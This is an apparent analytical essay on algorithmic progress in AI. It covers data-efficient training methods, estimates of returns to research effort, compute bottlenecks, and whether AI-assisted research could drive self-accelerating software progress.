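The comparison with the eight separate networks is more relevant to algorithmic progress. Using eight saved copies and the same data, the new method matched them after about 67 passes instead of 256, or 3.8 times fewer. Running the previous copy as a teacher adds about a third to the operations in each pass, so the overall saving is closer to 3x. This result satisfies claim 1, that some gains remain, for developers who have to reuse the same text many times. It doesn't show that developers with enough fresh text could save compute.

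### Practising on artificial patterns first

Another approach is to train a network on computer-generated patterns before it sees any language. In a cellular automaton, for example, every cell in a grid repeatedly changes its value according to the values around it, and the network has to predict the grid's next state. This requires finding a hidden rule from examples, which may be useful practice for language. A program can generate unlimited amounts of such data, and training on it in effect builds a prior into the network.

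Lee and colleagues (2026) reported that training on 164 million tokens of artificial data from cellular automata improved the perplexity of a model with 1.6 billion parameters by 5.7%. Perplexity is another way to express loss, and this improvement equals a fall in loss of about 0.06 in the units used here. Stern and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a smaller model and got a 5.4% improvement. They then changed the spread of the starting values for each token. This improved the model trained without artificial data by 9.0%, and the advantage of the cellular automata disappeared.

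When all the models had better starting values, artificial data still helped those trained on only 50 or 100 million tokens of language, but it no longer helped those trained on a billion. The models that used artificial data trained on it in addition to their language data, so they used more compute than the models they were compared with.

Stern and colleagues found that, with total compute held fixed, training on artificial data did not improve the prediction of ordinary text. They tried cellular automata, sequences of matching brackets and a made-up language of declarations and references. With 100 million tokens of text and 10^18 FLOP, reading the text again was always a better use of compute. By the usual formula, though, networks of the sizes they used could make only two or three passes through the text on that budget. Repeated text is still nearly as good as new text at that point,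 so the experiment wasn't a severe test of whether artificial data helps once repetition stops working.

They also found a likely reason for the poor results. A network's skill at the artificial task started to decline as soon as its language training began. Mixing in the artificial data throughout training prevented this, but it didn't significantly improve prediction of ordinary text for every kind of data they tried.

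### What the savings cost

| Experiment | Data | Compared with | Gain | Did it spend compute to save data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow with more frequent updates, in Dorner | Atari play | Rainbow's original settings | Over 10x less experience | Yes, up to 32x per sample |
| Up to four passes, in Stern and colleagues | Fixed text | The same amount of new text | Nearly equal results | No |
| One network, Kim and colleagues | 200 million tokens | Tuned standard training | 2.09x less text | Yes, 1.4 billion parameters and 8 passes |
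| Five networks, Kim and colleagues | 200 million tokens | Tuned standard training | 3.75x less text | Yes, about 16 passes each |
| Eight mathematics models, Kim and colleagues | 4 billion tokens | Default training on 73 billion tokens | 17.5x less text | Depends on the number of passes |
| Many saved copies, Mandal and colleagues | 100 million tokens | Slowrun's ordinary baseline | 12.9x less text | Yes, 960 passes |
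| Eight saved copies, Mandal and colleagues | 100 million tokens | Eight separate networks, 256 passes | Same loss in 67 passes | No, it saved compute |
| Cellular automata first, Stern and colleagues | 50 to 100 million tokens | Best training on text alone | Lower loss | Yes |
| Cellular automata first, Stern and colleagues | 100 million tokens, 10^18 FLOP | Repeating the text | None | No, total compute was equal |
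| Rewritten text, Edman and Fraser | BabyLM multilingual text | Their baseline | 11 points | Yes, counting the model that rewrote it |

These multiples can't be ranked because their baselines differ. Kim and colleagues compare their networks with standard training that already repeats the text as often as is useful, but the 12.9x figure uses a different baseline. Still, most of the large savings came from methods that used much more compute.

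### Whether leading models have become more sample efficient

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel doubts that sample efficiency has improved much, partly because other developers catch up so quickly. He cites a finding by Epoch AI that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. Anyone can question a closed model and train on its answers, but the answers don't reveal its architecture or settings. He argues that catching up would be harder if secret methods were driving progress.

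But useful methods are often public. Researchers showed the value of the Muon optimiser in an open contest to train a small model quickly, and developers have since used it in GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, two large open models. Fast catching up is therefore just as likely if progress comes from published methods as if it comes from data that others can copy, so it is mainly evidence against the importance of secret methods.

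Leading models should also have become somewhat more sample efficient by growing. The corrected scaling law from the first section implies that a network with 5 trillion parameters, Patel's guess for a leading model, could match Chinchilla's loss with about 265 billion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. That is about a fifth of the text without any new method, but it takes more than 13 times the compute. A fivefold reduction is small compared with the gap between people and machines, so the calculation doesn't contradict Patel's broader point.

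A direct test would apply several generations of leading training methods to the same text. Developers don't publish such tests, and they change their data along with everything else. Patel's doubt is plausible because developers with plenty of text had little reason to use methods like those in the table. For the same reason, slow progress at the frontier is weak evidence that faster progress is impossible. The Atari programs improved quickly once researchers started trying to make them learn from less experience.

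Patel's main concern is sample efficiency, which he defines by how much data a learner needs to become competent in a particular field, whereas most of the language experiments measure loss on ordinary web text. The mathematics experiment comes closest to his question and suggests that developers could teach some skills with much less text than they use now.

Developers of leading models already use reinforcement learning to produce what are in effect new training examples, using compute. As Patel describes it, a checker picks out the model's successful attempts at a task, and training makes the model more likely to repeat them. Experts still have to demonstrate skills that the model never gets right by itself.

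### Whether small gains would survive at large scale

The language experiments that start from random numbers and save the most text use 100 or 200 million tokens, about a hundred-thousandth of what a leading model reads. Kim and colleagues checked whether their gain shrinks by repeating the work with up to 1.6 billion tokens. They fitted a curve to the best loss each method could reach with D tokens:

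L = E + A/D^c

Suppose that two methods have the same E and c, and that only A differs. The standard method then needs D′ tokens to match what the better one does with D:

A_standard/D′^c = A_better/D^c

D′/D = (A_standard/A_better)^(1/c)

The right-hand side doesn't contain D, so the saving would be the same at every scale. The fitted values ranged from 0.23 to 0.24 for c and from 1.89 to 1.96 for E. Kim and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that the gain would persist.

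Those small differences matter a great deal when extrapolating that far. With E at 1.9 and c at 0.235, the standard method's loss at ten trillion tokens would be only about 0.15 above E. An error of 0.07 in E for either method is about half of that gap, enough to eliminate a fivefold saving or make it much larger. The curves support extrapolating to several billion tokens, but not to ten trillion.

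Other evidence on whether small-scale gains hold at larger scales is mixed. The benefit of cellular automata appeared at 100 million tokens but disappeared at a billion. Muon spread from small contests to some of the largest open models, but its purpose is to save compute rather than data. Small tests can also miss abilities that appear only at larger scales, such as learning from a prompt. A method might improve those abilities without improving grammar, or the reverse.

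Compute is a more immediate obstacle. A company that already spends all its compute on one pass through fresh text can't make 960 passes through a comparable amount. This will change if text becomes scarce relative to compute. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the stock of web text grows by 3% a year while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold. At those rates, compute per token rises about 3.9-fold a year and would be 74 times as high after a little over three years.

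Methods that use extra compute to save data would then be worth using in the largest training runs, and finding versions that need less compute, as Mandal and colleagues did, would count as algorithmic progress there. But if compute stopped growing, most of the data savings in the table would still require too much of it for leading models, so they give little support to claim 4, that gains would continue without more compute.

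## What research effort and compute further gains require

A better training method can exist but take too much research effort and compute to find. The experiments described so far compare known methods, so they don't measure the work of discovering them, including the many ideas that failed. Claim 2, that several orders of magnitude remain, would be true whether a thousandfold gain takes a hundred or a million times today's total research effort, but the gain would come much sooner in the first case.

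Returns to research, written r, is how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort means all the work so far, not only this year's. If it grows by a factor of F, then:

efficiency gain = F^r

| r | Efficiency gain when effort grows 16-fold (four doublings) | Growth in effort needed for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4x (two doublings) | 1,000,000x |
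| 1 | 16x (four doublings) | 1,000x |
| 1.4 | about 49x (5.6 doublings) | about 140x |

The pace of progress depends on how fast effort grows as well as on r. If cumulative effort triples every year, it grows 16-fold in two and a half years. If annual effort then stopped growing, the next 16-fold rise would take almost 14 years.

The value r = 1 is a threshold only if AI systems do the research, because a doubling of efficiency could then double the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Each further doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. At r = 1 that factor is 2, so the doubled workforce keeps progress steady. At r = 0.5 the factor is 4 and progress slows, while at r = 1.4 it is about 1.6 and progress speeds up.

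### Estimating r from past growth

The usual method divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort:

r = ln(yearly efficiency gain) / ln(yearly growth in effort)

Cunningham and colleagues measure effort as an average of researchers, compute for experiments and compute for running AI assistants. They weight each input by its share of spending, assuming that companies spend more on whatever contributes more. Nobody outside the companies knows those shares, but staff at leading developers grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold, so they assume effort tripled each year. Combining this with Ho and colleagues' estimate that efficiency also tripled each year, they get r = 1.

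That estimate combines different periods, because the efficiency figure covers 2012 to 2023 and the staff figures start in 2022. It is also only as good as the efficiency figure. Keeping effort growth at 3x a year and changing the efficiency estimate gives very different answers:

| Estimate of the yearly efficiency gain | Gain | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, including post-training and data | 10x | 2.1 |
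| Ho and colleagues, pretraining | 3x | 1.0 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at the compute of leading models | 2.5x | 0.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small training runs | 1.5x | 0.4 |
| Patel and Han, model recipes without newer data | 1.24x | 0.2 |
| Ho and colleagues, with Whitfill's possible correction | 1.13x | 0.1 |

The estimates that most nearly isolate algorithmic progress are among the lowest, although they are based on small experiments. The highest estimate includes gains from better data, so it overstates the returns to research on algorithms.

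Other published estimates are mostly above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, and notes that these rely on limited data and stylised assumptions. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, also conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. For language models, they assume that efficiency doubles every six months, a compromise between estimates of eight months for training and about four months for running finished models. The four-month estimate is based on prices, which also reflect cheaper hardware and lower profit margins.

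### From 1.4 to 1.2

Forethought starts from computer vision, the field with the best data, and adjusts the result for a future in which AI systems do all the research with a fixed supply of chips. Its version of r counts only the work of thinking up and designing improvements.

| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Efficiency in computer vision doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
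| Multiply by 2 | More efficient training also gives more capable AI researchers | 2.8 |
| Multiply by 1.45 | The vision data leave out post-training | 4 |
| Reduce to 3 | Compute for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/16 | Training runs would stop growing, so researchers couldn't look for methods that suit new scales | 1.7 |
| Subtract 0.5 | Improvements become harder to find as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

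The first adjustment changes what r measures. Doubling effective compute produces a more capable AI researcher, and Forethought estimates how many doublings in the number of copies of the original would be equally useful. Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5, so Forethought uses 2. This is reasonable for predicting how fast AI could improve itself. But algorithmic progress means a fall in the compute needed for a fixed ability, and a measure of that should leave out the factor of 2. The same calculation then gives an r of 0.6, so a 16-fold rise in effort would give about a 5x gain in efficiency instead of 28x.

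The 9/16 is the ratio of two halving times in image recognition, 9 months from Erdil and Besiroglu and 16 months from Hernandez and Brown. Forethought attributes the whole difference to scale, but the two studies also differ in method and in the accuracy they required. Results from language models give some independent support. Gundlach and colleagues' two yearly rates, listed earlier, imply doubling times of about 9 months at the compute of leading models and 21 months in small training runs. Their ratio of about 0.44 would justify a somewhat larger cut than 9/16, although almost all of the gain in small runs came from the transformer.

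The final subtraction depends on the distance to the ultimate limits, which is the most uncertain number in Forethought's model. Forethought assumes that software is ten orders of magnitude from its limits, that r falls linearly to zero as software approaches them, and that software advances by three orders of magnitude by 2030. r would end at about 0.85 if the limits were six orders of magnitude away and at about 1.4 if they were 16 away, so this guess is enough to determine whether r is above or below 1.

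Forethought puts a range of 0.4 to 3.6 around its median estimate of 1.2 for r. With 16 times as much effort, efficiency would increase 3x at the low end of the range and about 22,000x at the high end. Forethought puts the chance that r is above 1 at around 60%, but this follows directly from the width and shape it chose for the range. It says it doesn't put much faith in the specific numbers.

Even if r is 1.2, progress wouldn't speed up quickly at first. In Forethought's model, each doubling of software takes this many times as long as the one before:

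2^(p × (1/r − 1))

The parameter p measures how much faster research goes when more researchers work in parallel, and its median value is 0.3. With r at 1.2, the factor is about 0.97, so each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last. After ten doublings, or a thousandfold gain, a doubling would still take 71% as long as it did at the start. Most of the early speed in the simulations comes from the initial jump in research labour, which Forethought guesses would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast.

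### Whether growing compute did the work

Staff and compute grew together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the gains. Suppose r was 1 while both tripled every year, and each contributed equally. If compute then stopped growing, 16 times as much work by researchers would give a 4x gain, instead of the 16x gain from increasing both that much.

One reason to give compute much of the credit for algorithmic progress is that researchers need it to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Small tests can mislead researchers because many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale, as Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, has described, according to Epoch AI. Small tests can also miss ideas that work only at large scale. Teaching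 GPT-2 to reason before answering would plausibly have been a waste of time, so researchers could recognise the value of this idea only once models were larger.

Growing compute can also raise measured efficiency without any new discovery, as it did with the transformer. Epoch AI knows of no model of research returns that explicitly treats larger training runs as a source of progress, although Forethought applies a factor of 9/16 as a rough attempt to remove their effect. If much of the past gain came from methods like the transformer, whose measured efficiency rises with compute, r is lower than it looks.

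How much a shortage of compute slows research depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from how much compute and staff OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to staff when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. A high σ means that companies can readily replace either input with the other, while σ = 0 means that they need the two in fixed proportions.

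Suppose research labour and compute start out equally important, and a company gets 100 times as much research labour with no extra compute. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is 2.58, the company's total research effort rises about 35x. It rises 10x if σ is 1, and not at all if σ is 0.

Whitfill and Wu found both extreme values of σ. When they measured compute in raw operations, σ was 2.58. It fell to −0.10 when they instead counted the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading models. These experiments became more expensive as the models grew, yet companies kept shifting their spending towards compute, as if they had no substitute for it. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

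The data are too weak to show which of the two results is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and the staff counts include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company could run, which makes the second result especially doubtful. The estimate cited above for OpenAI in 2024 implies that research compute was nine times the compute of the final runs, not a third. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

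*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labour can replace human labour in research, but it deliberately leaves out limits on experimental compute, so it doesn't settle the question either. Forethought's simulations assume a σ of 1, which is between the two estimates.

#### Replies to the compute objection

Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. This holds for experiments that aim at a fixed level of capability, but Whitfill and Wu point out that it doesn't hold for experiments at the scale of the leading models. A more efficient algorithm produces a more capable model in both the experiment and the leading training run, but it doesn't increase the number of full-size experiments a company's chips can run.

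Forethought draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same fact. If the number of full-size experiments hasn't grown in recent years, its growth can't explain recent progress, and freezing compute wouldn't reduce it. Forethought also cites interviews in which AI researchers guessed that they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute, though few of them have experienced that situation. If they are right, cutting compute slows progress, but much less than proportionally.

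Cunningham and colleagues also offer a reply based on incentives. Researchers may have found methods that work best in large training runs because they expected large runs to be available. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that improve runs of a fixed size, as some academic laboratories already do. Past progress would then be a low estimate of what they could find. Epoch AI's writer suspects that such methods are hard to find, since otherwise people would probably have found them already, but this objection is weaker if few people have looked.

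### What AI systems add to the search

AI systems already make some discoveries about training. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found changes that cut a language model's training time by 1%. Anthropic has reported much larger gains on a test in which its models optimise a piece of training code. The average speedup rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026, according to self-reported figures that accompany *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of using AI in its own research. These figures show rapid improvement at optimising code. But faster code doesn't necessarily need fewer operations, and speedups on code with obvious room for improvement are a poor guide to the returns from improving an efficient system.

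The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, is a harder test because people have already worked on it for a long time. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that 82 successive improvements made training 33 times as fast. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each 1% of speedup took about 16 hours of work, most of it on ideas that failed. At that rate, the full 33-fold speedup would have taken about 5,600 hours, or less than three years of full-time work for one person. METR stresses that its estimate is very uncertain.

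METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on the 78th record. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but Cunningham and colleagues report that their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while people continued to get returns from further work. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot quickly picks the fruit within its reach, and more time doesn't help it get the rest. A better model might reach higher, so the plateau shows the limits of the agents that METR tested rather than the limits of the task.

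AI's uneven abilities could also limit the overall gain. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Total compute falls only by a factor of 1.98, because the other half is unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making code run faster, and less with new architectures. They therefore think AI could produce spurts of progress that end when the part AI hasn't improved uses most of the compute.

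#### Whether AI already speeds up its own improvement enough

Cunningham and colleagues combine these effects into a condition for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress would keep speeding up without growth in human labour or compute. They use Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which puts many tests on one scale. If u is the proportional rise in research effort from one extra point on the index, the condition is:

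r × u × 6.5 > 1

The 6.5 comes from how the index rises with training compute. With r = 1, each point has to raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than the model Anthropic released in February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. If AI had no benefit at the start of those 16 points, productivity rose by about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), which is below the 15% threshold.

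Anthropic's 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and researchers' labour is only one input to research. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4x to 2x, which would mean only 2% to 4% a point. But the threshold also depends on r. If efficiency improves 10x a year, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the 9% would exceed it. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the researchers call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

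Spending on AI assistance has since risen sharply. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. OpenAI also said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding assistance grew 100-fold in six months. Both figures are self-reported, and both measure research inputs rather than results. Anthropic reportedly found in September 2026 that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. This is also a company's judgement of itself, but it is a more direct indication of research progress than spending or lines of code.

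### Data that people can no longer supply

A shortage of good data could slow progress even if researchers and compute were plentiful. In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, Forethought argues that data quality is likely to be a bigger problem than quantity, because researchers can use the same data in every experiment and efficiency gains reduce the amount that training needs. Developers have improved their data largely by filtering out poor text and paying experts for demonstrations. Once AI systems surpass the best experts, people can't supply better demonstrations, so the systems have to produce their own by thinking for longer or by practising on tasks whose answers a program can check.

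Forethought also describes a "paradigm tax". Today's models can work with the transformer partly because people have written millions of tutorials, discussions and programs about it. If an AI system invents a replacement, only a handful of technical write-ups about it will exist, too few for models that learn inefficiently from data. The system might therefore be worse at research on its own invention than on the method it replaced. Developers could respond by generating many varied examples of the new method in use, which would take compute.

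Forethought expects these problems to slow a period of AI-driven progress by less than a factor of two and not to stop it from accelerating. It argues that they slow each new generation by about the same proportion. If every step takes 50% longer, later steps can still be shorter than earlier ones. The argument is weakest in assuming that this proportion stays the same. If each improvement in data beyond the human level took more compute than the last, r would keep falling. Forethought's best evidence against a large effect is that progress may not have slowed in the many areas where data is already close to the level of the best experts.

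A data shortage would directly reduce software progress and would affect algorithmic progress mainly by making AI researchers less capable. Forethought considers scale-dependent methods a more serious threat. If holding training compute constant halved the pace of algorithmic progress, r would also halve, which Forethought says could very plausibly prevent an acceleration. The series of adjustments that lowers its estimate of r from 1.4 to 1.2 already includes a cut of about that size, so halving the 1.2 would double-count the effect.

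### Observations that would show returns falling

Returns would be falling if research effort grew faster while efficiency at a fixed ability improved no faster than before. If effort and efficiency both triple every year, r stays at 1, even though each researcher contributes less to the yearly gain. If effort starts to grow tenfold a year and efficiency still only triples, r falls to about 0.48. It also falls if effort keeps tripling while the yearly efficiency gain shrinks. A drop in that gain from 3x to 2x and then 1.5x would take r from 1 to 0.63 and then 0.37.

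The recent surge in AI assistance makes it practical to test whether returns to research effort are falling, provided that researchers count the assistance as effort. One possible measure of efficiency is the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's loss. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this time fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year. If the rate is no higher in 2027 and 2028, after the rise in spending has had time to take effect, returns at that level of performance have probably fallen. Testing only GPT-2's level isn't enough, because the compute needed to match it must eventually approach a minimum, even if the compute needed for harder abilities continues to fall. The evidence would be stronger if gains also stalled at several higher levels, with the training data held fixed.

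Algorithmic progress could slow because of a shortage of compute rather than ideas. Developers could distinguish these causes by randomly assigning more staff to some research teams and more compute to others. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper approach, in which research managers are asked how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.
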